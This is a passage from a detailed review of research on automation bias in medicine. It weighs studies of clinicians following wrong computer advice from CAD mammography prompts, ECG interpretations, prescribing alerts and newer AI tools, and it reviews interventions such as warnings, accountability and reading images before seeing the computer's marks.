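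That method is good at measuring what prompts add, but it can hide automation bias. A radiologist who knows prompts are coming may search less thoroughly the first time. If CAD then marks a cancer the radiologist would normally have seen, it counts as a success for CAD. If CAD does not mark it, the cancer may go unnoticed until the woman has symptoms, and the study cannot show that she would have been better off without CAD.

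Defenders of CAD also blamed radiologists for using it wrongly. The FDA requires radiologists to interpret the images before seeing the prompts, and not to disregard a suspicious area because CAD left it unmarked. Carol Lee, who chaired the American College of Radiology's breast imaging commission, said that CAD "has to be used properly" and that nobody knew how widespread misuse was, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiologists pan study critical computer aided detection*.

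Misuse could explain why CAD did less well in everyday practice than in CADET II, but it hardly rules out automation bias, since a radiologist who looks at the prompts first, or drops a finding because CAD did not mark it, is using the computer's output in place of a careful search. Lee's reply is more useful for its claim that training and supervision could prevent the harm. The result of CADET II is compatible with that claim, but the British readers differed from the American ones in so many other ways that their four days of training may have had little to do with the result.

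## Systematic reviews of automation bias and their disagreement about its cause

None of the screening studies could show why radiologists who used CAD missed cancers. A systematic review searches the literature by fixed rules and compares all the studies that qualify, so it can look for causes across many tools and tasks. Three systematic reviews of automation bias, published between 2012 and 2025, all conclude that people follow wrong computer advice, but they explain it differently. The best-known figure from these reviews, a 26% higher risk of a wrong decision after wrong advice, comes from only four experiments.

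### Seventy-four studies, four of them pooled

Goddard searched five databases between September 2009 and January 2010 and published the review with Roudsari and Wyatt in 2012. Her thesis describes it in more detail. The search combined terms for automation or decision support with terms for human behaviour and error, and found 13,821 papers. She kept 74 that measured how people used a computer aid, not just how accurate the aid was. About 30 were in health care, nearly half of them on CAD, and about 26 were in aviation. To check her screening, a second person applied the same criteria to 100 of the abstracts and chose 17, including all 13 that Goddard had chosen.

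Most of the studies were too different to combine, but Goddard pooled four that compared decisions made after wrong computer output with a control group's decisions.

| | Wrong decisions with wrong computer output | Wrong decisions in the control group | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillson, ECGs | 55 of 63 (87%) | 40 of 57 (70%) | 1.24 (1.02 to 1.51) |
| Tsai, ECGs | 93 of 180 (52%) | 78 of 180 (43%) | 1.19 (0.96 to 1.48) |
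| Southern, ECG | 45 of 112 (40%) | 25 of 98 (26%) | 1.57 (1.05 to 2.37) |
| Sowan, drug orders | 38 of 72 (53%) | 29 of 72 (40%) | 1.31 (0.92 to 1.87) |
| All four | 231 of 427 (54%) | 172 of 407 (42%) | 1.26 (1.11 to 1.44) |

The risk ratio is the share of wrong decisions with the computer output divided by the share without it, so a ratio of 1.26 means a relative increase of 26%. Wrong decisions rose by about 12 percentage points, from a very high starting level. For doctors who were wrong only 10% of the time unaided, the same ratio would mean an increase to 12.6%, but there is no evidence that the ratio would be the same for them.

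Three of the four experiments used ECG printouts, and none used CAD prompts or prescribing alerts. In the fourth, by Sowan, nurses looked for errors in orders for children's drug infusions and missed more in computer-generated orders than in handwritten ones. This is a doubtful example of automation bias, because a computer-generated order is not advice about whether the order is right, and its layout may have led the nurses to miss errors. Leaving this experiment out hardly changes the result, as the other three give a ratio of about 1.26, with an interval from 1.09 to 1.44.

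The four results varied no more than chance would produce, according to a statistical test. But with so few studies, the test could only have detected large differences, and the results did not all measure the same thing. For Tsai's experiment, Goddard counted wrong readings of any kind. If she had counted agreement with the computer's wrong diagnosis, the ratio would have been almost 2. For Southern's experiment, her totals of 112 and 98 are exactly twice the number of residents in each group, so she seems to have counted each resident once for reading the ECG and again for choosing a treatment.

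The pooled analysis also treats all 834 decisions as independent, although many came from the same people. As Pilbery pointed out about ECG studies, this tends to make confidence intervals too narrow. But the interval would include no effect only if the 834 decisions were equivalent to fewer than about 260 independent ones. The four experiments are therefore fairly good evidence that wrong output causes errors, but much weaker evidence of how many errors it causes.

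Goddard also drew a funnel plot, which shows each study's result against its precision. One side of the plot is often emptier if small studies with disappointing results have gone unpublished, but Goddard acknowledges that four points are too few to show such a gap. Publication bias may not be a serious problem here, because most of the studies she reviewed had other aims and reported automation bias only incidentally, so journals would probably have published them whatever they found about it. Selective reporting is more worrying, because researchers whose participants coped well with wrong advice had little reason to report those cases separately.

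Four further studies recorded clinicians' answers before and after they used a computer. Clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 6% of cases in Friedman's study of diagnostic programs, 7% in Westbrook's study, 8% in Berner's and 11% in McKibbon's.

These rates are less consistent than they look. Only 29% of the first answers in Westbrook's study were right, so a harmful switch in 7% of cases means that clinicians abandoned about a quarter of their right answers, compared with 15% in Friedman's study. But Westbrook's clinicians also gained more from the computer. Half of their final answers were right, so they must have corrected about four wrong answers for each right one they abandoned, compared with two in Friedman's study.

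McKibbon's participants looked things up in electronic information sources they chose, and received no advice about a particular case. Goddard describes Westbrook's study as similar. A doctor who misreads a reference article may switch from a right answer to a wrong one without using a computer's output in place of their own judgement.

### What seems to strengthen or weaken the bias

Goddard also collected the factors that the 74 studies had linked to automation bias or to complacency, which is monitoring an automated system too little because it seems to be working.

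| Factor | Reported effect | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Little experience of the task | Stronger bias, though experienced people also show it | Clinical: diagnostic programs, skin lesions, CAD |
| Low confidence in one's own answer | Stronger | Clinical (skin lesions) and simulations with several tasks |
| High trust in the aid | Stronger | Mostly aviation and other non-clinical simulations |
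| Heavy workload or time pressure | Usually stronger, but harder trials improved performance in one study | Aviation |
| Feeling accountable for the decision | Weaker | Aviation |
| Training with the aid | Weaker in some studies, no effect in another | Aviation |
| Prominent advice on the screen | Stronger in one study, no effect in another | Clinical for the effect, aviation for its absence |
| Information instead of commands, or up-to-date confidence levels | Weaker | Aviation |

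The clinical studies mostly concern differences between users. Hospitals could change workload, time pressure and accountability, but the evidence on these factors comes almost entirely from simulated flight. A pilot who must act within seconds while flying the aircraft may respond to pressure differently from a doctor with a full waiting room.

Even the clinical evidence on experience is weaker than the table suggests, since neither Goddard's later experiment nor the one in Brno found a significant protective effect.

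Goddard thought trust was possibly the strongest influence, although the trust people report may be a result of following the aid rather than a cause. She used the list to choose hypotheses for her own experiment, which is probably its best use.

### Divided attention

Researchers had usually studied complacency and automation bias separately. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) argued that the two overlap and that attention is central to both, so their explanation does not depend on trust alone.

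When someone has to watch an automated system that rarely fails while doing other jobs, each look at the system takes time away from those jobs and nearly always confirms that all is well. The person gradually looks less often, and isn't watching when the system does fail. Checking a more reliable aid reveals a problem less often, which also explains why some of the studies in Goddard's review found that a very reliable aid can cause more missed failures than a mediocre one.

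Skitka's flight task fits this account well, because the joystick kept the students busy and even a glance at a gauge had a cost.

If competing tasks cause automation bias, it should largely disappear when people have only one thing to do. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency when people were doing several tasks at once, and by 2017 most human-factors researchers thought that automation bias, too, occurred only then.

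Commission errors are harder to explain this way. A doctor who accepts a false ECG diagnosis usually has the tracing on the same sheet of paper and may be doing nothing else. The account can still cover such cases if attention means more than looking, since people can look at contrary evidence and barely take it in. But if the doctor had no competing task, something else must have kept them from taking it in.

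### When checking is the difficult part

Lyell and Coiera tested the multitasking view in their 2017 review. They searched nine databases for studies from 1983 to 2015 and found 890 papers, of which 40 qualified. Only six were in health care, far fewer than in Goddard's review. One likely reason is that Lyell and Coiera included only studies whose participants could have done the task themselves and checked whether the computer was right.

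They noted whether each study involved one task or several, and rated each task for verification complexity, the mental work it takes to check whether the computer is right. They found automation bias in single tasks as well. These were typically diagnostic tasks, not monitoring tasks, and had high verification complexity.

Suppose a cockpit aid reports that an engine's oil pressure is too low. The pilot checks this by finding the gauge and seeing whether the needle is in the red zone. This takes one observation and one comparison, and the answer is yes or no.

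When an ECG machine prints "atrial fibrillation", the doctor has to decide whether the rhythm is really irregular by comparing about a dozen intervals between beats on a ten-second tracing. The doctor then searches the leads for P waves and judges whether each small bump is a P wave, a muscle tremor or electrical noise. If P waves precede most beats, extra beats may be causing the irregularity, so the doctor examines the shape and timing of the odd ones. The doctor must keep all these findings in mind while weighing them against each other, and can still reach the wrong conclusion.

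A doctor who fully checks the computer's interpretation has more or less read the ECG from scratch. A pilot's warning aid can save work even if the pilot checks every warning, because glancing at one gauge is quicker than constantly watching them all. The ECG printout saves much less work unless the doctor skips part of the check, though it still helps a little because confirming a named rhythm is easier than thinking of it.

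The idea also helps explain why omission errors are hard to prevent. A mammogram reader can check a CAD prompt by judging one marked area, but must search the whole image to check that CAD was right to leave it unmarked. Similarly, a prescriber can check an alert by looking up one drug, but must look up every drug on the list to check that the system was right to give no alerts.

Skitka's results seem to contradict this explanation, because the students made many errors even though they could have checked the aid by glancing at a gauge. Lyell and colleagues suggest in their prescribing study that the complexity of simultaneous tasks seems to add up, which could explain this. A gauge that is easy to check on its own becomes hard to check for someone who is also steering.

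This makes the disagreement with Parasuraman and Manzey smaller than it appears. In both accounts, people check less when their mental capacity is stretched. The accounts differ on whether this happens only when people have other tasks, and the clinical experiments support Lyell and Coiera. Tsai's residents had only ECGs to read, and the medical students who used the faulty prescribing software had no second task in most scenarios, but wrong computer output still influenced both groups.

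There is much less evidence that difficult checks cause the bias. The diagnosis and monitoring studies also differed in their participants, how reliable the aids were, and how hard the tasks were without any aid. Any of these differences could produce a link between verification complexity and bias across such studies.

The combined account also risks explaining every result. Researchers can attribute overreliance on an easily checked aid to people's other tasks, and overreliance in people with no other tasks to the difficulty of checking. To avoid this, they would need to measure mental load separately, before they know how much bias a task produces.

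When verification complexity is very high, people may accept a wrong output because they lack the skill to check it, which is not automation bias. Lyell and Coiera tried to avoid this problem by including only studies whose participants could verify the computer's output. But ability varies from case to case, and Tsai's residents often misread the ECGs that the computer had misread, even without a printout.

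### Longer prescribing scenarios made no difference

Lyell and colleagues varied complexity directly in their prescribing experiment. They counted each condition, symptom, test result, earlier treatment, allergy, observation and requested drug as one piece of information. The simple scenarios had six pieces and the complex ones had 17. A prescribing error can arise from a combination of two pieces, and the number of possible pairs rose from 15 in the simple scenarios to 136 in the complex ones.

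The faulty software did slightly less damage in the longer, complex scenarios than in the simple ones, and neither missed errors nor wrongly withheld drugs differed significantly between the two (p = 0.46 and p = 0.35). If more complexity meant more bias, the software should have done more damage in the complex scenarios.

This is evidence against the broad claim that complex tasks increase automation bias, but much weaker evidence against the narrower claim about verification. To check a false alert, a student had to open the page on the drug in the alert and compare it with the patient's details. Longer scenarios had more details to compare, but the student still had only one page to read.

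Missed errors are a better test, because a student who wanted to check every drug had to look up eight instead of three. But the longer lists did not make the errors noticeably harder to find even for students without decision support, so the experiment may not have made checking difficult enough.

The students who missed errors had a lower mental load, which suggests they may have decided that checking was not worth the effort, rather than being too stretched to check. Easier checking might not have helped the students who looked up a safe drug and still withheld it, either.

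A more direct experiment would give all students the same false alerts and change only the work needed to check them. Half of the students, chosen at random, would see the relevant line of the drug reference at the top of the page, while the others would have to find it in a long entry. If verification complexity causes the bias, the second group should follow more of the false alerts.

### Explanations that do not make checking easier

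Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experimental studies published between 2015 and April 2025, mostly of people working with AI. Eleven were in health care. The studies had 19,774 participants, but 9,000 of them took part in one experiment on identifying aircraft.

Romeo and Conti confirm that trust and task difficulty affect automation bias, and conclude that professional experience is the best protection against it. They find less support than Goddard's review did for some other factors. Confidence did not protect less experienced clinicians, and in an experiment on choosing job candidates, emphasising people's responsibility did not make them check more. That experiment had only 93 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect.

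Romeo and Conti found that explaining an AI system's advice often fails to make it less misleading, as many developers hope it will, and sometimes makes matters worse. In one study, 92 radiologists read mammograms with heatmaps, which colour the areas that most influenced the software. The heatmaps improved accuracy when the software was right, but encouraged overdiagnosis when it was wrong. In other studies, complicated explanations increased mental load, and very simple ones were especially misleading when the advice was wrong.

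Verification complexity is a plausible reason. A heatmap shows where the software found something suspicious but not whether it is cancer, so the radiologist still has to make the same difficult judgement. It may also discourage the radiologist from searching the rest of the image. If so, an explanation should help only when it makes a wrong answer easier to recognise.

An experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which 731 people solved mazes with help from AI, supports this. According to Romeo and Conti, it found that explanations could reduce overreliance under certain conditions, and that people valued easy explanations more when the task was hard. However, a proposed route through a maze is easy to check, unlike most medical diagnoses.

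Three of the 35 studies found no automation bias. Their participants tended to accept advice that matched what they already believed and to resist advice that did not. In one study, people were more inclined to follow a recommendation to end a low-scoring teacher's contract when the teacher's name sounded Moroccan than when it was Dutch. The other two studies, of police officers and mental health decisions, also attributed acceptance of the advice to confirmation bias.

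Romeo and Conti reply that these studies do not account for people who say they are reluctant to use AI but follow its wrong advice anyway. They also suggest that mental health practitioners may be unusually averse to AI. Neither point accounts for the results. Confirmation bias could operate alongside automation bias, as may have happened in Southern's experiment when a wrong printout matched the residents' own reading.

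### Different definitions and missing controls

The reviews cannot settle how common automation bias is, partly because researchers use the term for different things. Goddard tries to distinguish it from complacency, while Romeo and Conti treat the two as interchangeable. *Automation bias* (Gadala, 2017) uses the term for any decision error that people make with a tool but would not make without it. That would include errors by mammogram readers who were merely distracted by false prompts.

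Romeo and Conti searched for papers that mentioned automation bias, overreliance or cognitive bias. They could easily have missed studies that tested wrong advice and found no harm, because those studies may not have used these terms. They also excluded studies that did not explore the mental causes of the bias in enough detail. Their collection is therefore useful for comparing explanations of the bias, but unsuitable for estimating how often it occurs.

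A more basic weakness is that few studies had a control condition without the computer. Lyell and Coiera found that few of the 40 studies they reviewed tested whether errors were significantly more common with the computer than without it. Goddard could pool only four of the 74 studies in her review. In Romeo and Conti's review, the most common measure was agreement with wrong advice, which also counts errors people would have made without the advice.

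Without that comparison, a review can make the harm look much larger than it was. Romeo and Conti, for example, repeat the large drops in accuracy from the Brno ECG experiment as the effect of wrong diagnoses, although those drops probably also include the effect of losing correct ones.

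## Experiments on changing how computer advice is presented

Researchers can test remedies for automation bias without agreeing on its cause. They have held people accountable for their decisions, changed where or when the computer's advice appears, and warned users that the advice may be wrong. Some of these changes reduced the errors people made after wrong advice, but most of the experiments tested people with no medical training.

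### Making people answer for their decisions

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) gave students a simulated flight task and told some of them they would have to justify their strategies and results. Students who expected to answer for their overall accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors. Cummings (2006) reports in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that these students also did better on the task as a whole. They therefore don't seem to have lost the benefit of correct advice.

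*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar result. Fifty-two undergraduates identified targets in simulated combat, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those the researchers made accountable.

It is less clear that accountability helps professionals. In *Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues report that making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance in a simulator. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this might be because they were more conscientious to begin with. Pilots already answer for the safety of real flights, so having to explain themselves to an experimenter may add little.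 The same is probably true of doctors.

*Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) found only two studies of accountability in people working with automation. Wilkins notes that researchers had been present as authority figures in earlier accountability experiments, and that nobody knew how long the effect of accountability lasted. In Wilkins's experiment, people who expected an interview played a computer game differently even with no authority figure present, but the experiment measured game scores, not errors after wrong advice. A hospital could hardly interview a doctor about every ECG, so it would need the effect to last beyond the interview.

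### Where a diagnosis appears in the list

A busy doctor may not read far down the list of diseases that a program such as QMR produces. In *Clinician performance and prominence of diagnoses* (2003), Berner and Maisiak studied how physicians' diagnoses were related to how prominently the program displayed its own. This was the clinical study on which Goddard based the conclusion that prominent advice can strengthen automation bias.

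Designers should not necessarily make the advice less prominent, because they can't know in advance which of a program's diagnoses will be wrong and would make the correct ones less prominent too. Novotny and colleagues suggested another option, printing several diagnoses, but their experiment was not a fair test of it.

The top diagnosis also tends to best fit the findings entered, so a doctor might favour it without the program's help. Researchers would have to show different doctors the same diagnoses in different orders to measure the effect of position alone.

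### Searching before the marks appear

In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022), Kunar tested the FDA's rule that readers should search a mammogram before seeing the CAD marks. The participants were 20 volunteers at the University of Warwick who had never trained as mammogram readers. Kunar pasted images of real cancers onto mammograms without cancer, and participants learned to recognise these cancers before the experiment.

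Each participant then judged 1,000 images, 100 of which contained a cancer. A red box marked the cancer in 60 of these and a harmless area in another 20, while the remaining 20 had no box. A quarter of the healthy images also had a box. Participants did the task once with the boxes visible from the start, and once with the boxes appearing only after they had given a first answer, which they could then change.

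Participants missed 21% of the cancers when they searched before seeing the boxes, compared with 29% when they saw the boxes from the start, and they raised no more false alarms. The improvement was clearest for cancers where the box was in the wrong place (p < 0.001). For cancers with no box, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14).

Searching first also reduced the benefit of correct boxes. Participants missed 11% of correctly marked cancers when they searched first and 6% when they saw the boxes immediately. Kunar suggests that people who had already answered were more inclined to dismiss a mark that conflicted with their answer.

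Whether this order reduces misses overall therefore depends on how often the marks are right. Searching first raised the miss rate for correctly marked cancers by 5 percentage points. If the overall miss rates count every cancer equally, it must have lowered the rate for the others by about 27.5 points, and it would stop reducing misses overall if the program marked more than about 85% of cancers correctly. If the overall rates instead give equal weight to the three kinds of cancer image, the reduction is 14.5 points and the threshold is about 74%. ImageChecker correctly marked 75% of the cancers in the British trial.

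Some of the gain may come from the way Kunar scored the answers. Participants reported only whether an image contained a cancer, not where it was, so someone who trusted a misplaced box would get credit for finding a cancer elsewhere. Kunar thinks participants did trust the boxes, assuming that CAD had found something they had missed. But the same trust should have caused more false alarms on healthy images with boxes, and there was no significant increase (p = 0.64).

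Participants who searched first also looked at every image twice, for an average of about 1.3 seconds and then half a second. No comparison group looked twice without seeing any boxes, so the second look itself may have helped.

Some evidence suggests that people search less carefully when they know marks are coming. Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman tracked eye movements and found that people looked at less of an image before CAD appeared than when they had no CAD. Kunar takes the lower miss rate as evidence against this "safety net" problem. However, participants in Kunar's experiment had CAD in both conditions, so it can't show whether they searched less thoroughly than they would have without it.

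Kunar also tested whether people would use CAD when it was optional. Another 20 untrained volunteers gave an answer and then decided whether to see any boxes. They asked for CAD in only 34% of trials, and not significantly more often when the image contained a cancer. Participants missed 32% of the cancers when CAD was optional and 26% when the boxes were always visible, but their false alarm rate was 17% instead of 30%, partly because they usually didn't see the false boxes. They were not always very careful, and Kunar had to discard 14% of the responses, nearly all because participants had answered in less than a fifth of a second.

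### Warning users that the computer makes mistakes

General advice to check a computer's output was not enough for the medical students in the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues. In a second study for NASA, Skitka compared three kinds of instruction by having 144 students do the flight task, alone or in pairs. Six of the automated directives were wrong.

| Instruction | Wrong directives followed, out of six |
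|---|---|
| You can check the directives | 3.84 |
| You must check the directives | 3.31 |
| You must check them, with an explanation of omission and commission errors | 2.59 |

Only the explanation significantly reduced commission errors. Adding the word "Verify" to each directive made no difference, and neither did a second crew member. None of these measures reduced omission errors.

Warnings about CAD can have a similar effect if they are strong enough. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, ran three experiments, each with 40 people untrained in reading mammograms. In the first, half the participants read that CAD greatly helps people find cancers, and the other half read that it could cause them to miss a cancer if used incorrectly. This mild warning had no effect on their errors.

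In the next experiment, Kunar and Watson told half of the participants to use the marks. They told the other half that the marks were often wrong and should be ignored. When a mark was in the wrong place, the warned participants missed fewer cancers (p = 0.04) and raised fewer false alarms (p = 0.03). They missed no more of the correctly marked cancers than the other group did, presumably because they could not entirely ignore the bright red boxes.

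Half of the images in that experiment contained a cancer. When only 10% did, the warning still reduced false alarms after wrong marks (p = 0.005), but it no longer reduced misses. This is a serious limitation for screening, where cancer is much rarer.

The warning did not significantly reduce how often people missed cancers the computer had not marked in either experiment. Together with Skitka's result for omission errors, this suggests that warnings make people more sceptical of advice they see but do not make them search better when there is none.

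The comparison also exaggerates what a warning could achieve in practice. The other group was told to use the marks, and no group received neutral instructions, so part of the difference may be due to that encouragement. A hospital would also have little reason to buy CAD and tell its radiologists to ignore it. A more useful test would give radiologists accurate figures for how often the program misses cancers and marks healthy tissue.

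### Showing the computer's opinion only on request

*Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* (2010) describes a different approach, tried by a Dutch group. Radiologists often see a cancer but judge it harmless, an error that ordinary prompts are not meant to prevent. The group therefore built a workstation that displayed no prompts unless the reader clicked on a suspicious area. If the program had found something there, the workstation outlined it and showed a score for how likely it was to be cancer, and otherwise it showed nothing.

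In Kunar's optional CAD, asking for help revealed every mark on the image. Readers who instead click on one area do not see false marks elsewhere, but they also get no help with a cancer they have overlooked.

Four screening radiologists and five other people with some skill in reading mammograms each read 120 cases with and without this interactive CAD. Forty of the cases contained a cancer that the original screening had missed. The researchers measured sensitivity at false alarm rates between 0 and 10%, so readers could not improve their results by calling more cases suspicious.

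| | Without CAD | With interactive CAD | Reader's and computer's scores combined by formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four radiologists | 24.9% | 29.3% | 32.7% |
| Five other readers | 25.2% | 39.2% | 33.0% |
| All nine readers | 25.1% | 34.8% | 32.9% |

The nine readers as a group improved significantly (p = 0.012), and interactive CAD did not significantly increase their average reading time. But most of the gain came from the five who were not radiologists. Three of the four radiologists improved and one got worse. Applying the study's statistical test to the radiologists alone gives a p-value of about 0.38, so their gain could easily be due to chance.

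For the last column, the researchers calculated a weighted average of each reader's unaided score and the computer's score. For the radiologists, this average performed slightly better than their own use of CAD. The difference is uncertain with so few readers, but it suggests that the radiologists may have given the computer too little weight rather than too much.

Readers clicked on only about half of the false marks, so the workstation spared them many distractions. But the sensitivity figures combine the 33 cancers that the program found with the seven it missed, so they don't show how readers responded to wrong advice. A reader who clicked on one of the seven missed cancers and got no response might have become less suspicious of it.

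The Dutch experiment also compared interactive CAD with no CAD, not with ordinary prompts. Kunar reports that Hupse and colleagues compared interactive CAD directly with ordinary prompts in 2013 and found it more effective for detecting masses. However, cancers were common among their cases, some mammograms appeared more than once, and readers made limited use of interactive CAD.

### Covering the computer's ECG report

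Doctors who use ECG machines often hear similar advice about timing. McLaren (2022), writing for emergency physicians, quotes the ECG expert Grauer, who tells non-experts to cover the computer's report, read the tracing, and then compare the two. Grauer lets experts look at the report before or after the tracing, as long as they check every statement in it. McLaren cites good evidence that wrong reports mislead doctors, but no experiment on whether covering the report helps.

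The ECG experiments from Hillson's to Kashou's compared readings with and without the computer's diagnosis. None compared doctors who saw the diagnosis immediately with doctors who saw it after giving their own reading. The closest evidence on this timing question is Kunar's experiment, in which 20 untrained people looked at altered mammograms.

Experiments show that answering before seeing the computer's advice does not fully protect clinicians from automation bias. Goddard's general practitioners had already typed a prescription when the simulated advice appeared, yet wrong advice still led them to give up some correct answers. They might have given up more if they had seen the advice first, but nobody tested that.

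Covering the report may also disadvantage the non-experts whom Grauer advises to do it, because they often have the most to gain from a correct report. In the study by Mant and colleagues, for example, British general practitioners made about five times as many errors about atrial fibrillation as the software did. If doctors like these became attached to their own first reading, as Kunar's participants may have done, they could reject more correct diagnoses than wrong ones. They might also lose much of the time a printout saves.

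Researchers could test whether doctors should read an ECG before seeing the computer's diagnosis. They would give doctors ECGs with a realistic mix of correct and wrong computer diagnoses, and randomly assign them to see each diagnosis immediately, after writing down their own reading, or not at all. Comparing the first two groups would show whether reading first improves accuracy. The researchers could also compare the second group's initial readings with the third group's to see whether doctors read the tracing less carefully when they expect the computer's help.

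## What the earlier evidence says about machine-learning tools

Most new medical image software learns from examples instead of applying rules that programmers wrote. Doctors also consult large language models such as ChatGPT. The older experiments tested neither kind of tool. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease consultations, cites evidence that doctors accepted false ECG diagnoses and false prescribing alerts. From this evidence, it predicts that language models will lead to similar errors, such as starting HIV treatment too early in a patient who also has a fungal infection.

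The prediction is reasonable as far as clinicians are concerned, because they still have to judge a computer's answer that is usually right and often hard to check. The tools have changed much more. They are generally more accurate than their predecessors, they may make mistakes that a person would not, and some give reasons for their answers. Any of these differences could change how often clinicians follow wrong advice, so the prediction needs direct tests.

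### Wrong AI advice on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues reported an experiment with 27 radiologists. Each rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks, and was shown a suggested rating for each one, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which presumably built some trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

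| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was correct | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were correct, the three groups of radiologists did equally well. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. The ECG experiment in Brno had a similar pattern, and Romeo and Conti's review also concluded that experience protects people. Even so, the very experienced radiologists wrongly rated more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions.

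These drops of 37 to 60 percentage points overstate the harm because they include the loss of correct advice. The large drops reported from Brno probably include it too. The radiologists never rated mammograms without a suggestion, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Radiologists often disagree about neighbouring BI-RADS categories, so their unaided accuracy may have been well below 80%. But they would be very unlikely to get only a fifth of the ratings right on their own.

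Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, did include unaided readings. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read them again with a commercial AI program, which marked suspicious areas and gave each a score from 10 to 100. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the program missed and 14 healthy women whose mammograms it marked.

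For cancers that the program missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it (p < 0.01). This 32-point drop is larger than the 25-point drop that Alberdi and colleagues found for unprompted cancers in 2004. Unlike the 2004 result, it comes from the same people reading the films with and without AI.

The result for healthy women is more surprising. On films that the program had wrongly marked, specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so the readers recalled fewer of these women even though the program had flagged them. One explanation is that the program gave its marks scores, which CAD did not, and a score of 10 out of 100 may look more like reassurance than a warning. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy woman whose film had three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wanted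 to recall her without AI, but only two did with it.

The readers may also have become more reluctant to recall anyone by the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity whatever the program displayed. Every reader did the unaided round first, so the design can't rule this out. Starting half of the readers with AI would have been a better test. If readers also recalled fewer of the 26 cancers that the program marked correctly, general reluctance would be a likely cause.

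Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes. On the missed cancers, readers fixed their gaze on 0.47 points per second without AI and 0.44 with it, a fall of about 6%. That small change alone seems unlikely to have nearly halved the number of cancers they found. Many readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the program had not marked it, as Alberdi and colleagues suspected of CAD users. But an average over the whole film could hide a larger change in the area containing the cancer. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that in another eye-tracking study, radiologists with AI spent more time looking at the areas it flagged and less at the rest of the breast.

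These experiments are good evidence that radiologists still follow wrong advice from newer tools. They are little help in estimating how often this happens in a clinic, because 30% of the later suggestions in the first experiment were wrong, and the program's reading was wrong for almost half of the films in the second.

### Do the new tools fail in the same places as people?

The older programs tended to fail on the same cases as clinicians. A machine-learning program may fail on different ones, because it can pick up patterns that no radiologist would use.

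Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers on X-rays of arms and hands. The researchers had trained the AI program on a large public collection of X-rays, and it did well on images from that collection. But it was right on only 12 (57%) of the 21 hospital examinations in the experiment.

Each participant judged three of the examinations, first without help, then with a heatmap, and finally with the program's diagnosis and its stated confidence.

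| | Without AI | With heatmap | With heatmap and diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the program was right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| Accuracy when the program was wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |

Without AI, the participants did better on the examinations that the program got wrong than on those it got right. The reverse happened with CAD in the British trial. If people and programs make mistakes on different examinations, combining their readings well could be more accurate than relying on either alone. But deferring to the program could also do more harm, because people would abandon more correct answers. The program misread only nine examinations, which is too few to establish that this pattern holds for machine learning in general.

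The participants gained 13.4 points when the program was right and lost 4.8 when it was wrong, so a program that was right about 26% of the time would break even. This figure is probably too low. Participants judged one image at a time without AI but had seen the whole examination by the time they saw the program's diagnosis, so some of the gain may come from the extra images. They also answered several times, and no group did so without AI, so some of the gain may come from repetition.

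Students' accuracy seemed to fall more than qualified radiographers' when the program was wrong (9.6 points against 4.3), and students said more often that its diagnosis had changed their minds (33% of the time against 19%). Students may therefore need more protection, but the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly.

Machine-learning errors can also be concentrated in one group of patients. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, deliberately built models with this fault. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Such a model could be fairly accurate on average in a hospital with mostly younger patients and still mislead doctors on a ward for elderly people nearly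 every day.

### Whether explanations protect clinicians

Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians would notice a fault like this if they could see which parts of an X-ray influenced the model's prediction. In the study, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read short cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. They judged how likely it was that each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each participant judged two cases without AI, three with a standard model's predictions and three with a biased model's. A randomly chosen half of the participants also saw heatmaps over the chest X-rays.

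| Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased model (estimated benefit 2.3 points, 95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The test was fairly favorable to the heatmaps, because they plainly highlighted irrelevant parts of the image, such as bones with the low density typical of old age. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice this and stop relying on the model.

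The loss from the biased model was about four times the gain from the standard one. To leave these clinicians no worse off, a model without heatmaps would have to behave like the standard one in about 80% of cases (11.3 / (2.9 + 11.3)). This percentage differs slightly from the usual break-even accuracy because the standard model was sometimes wrong and the biased one was sometimes right.

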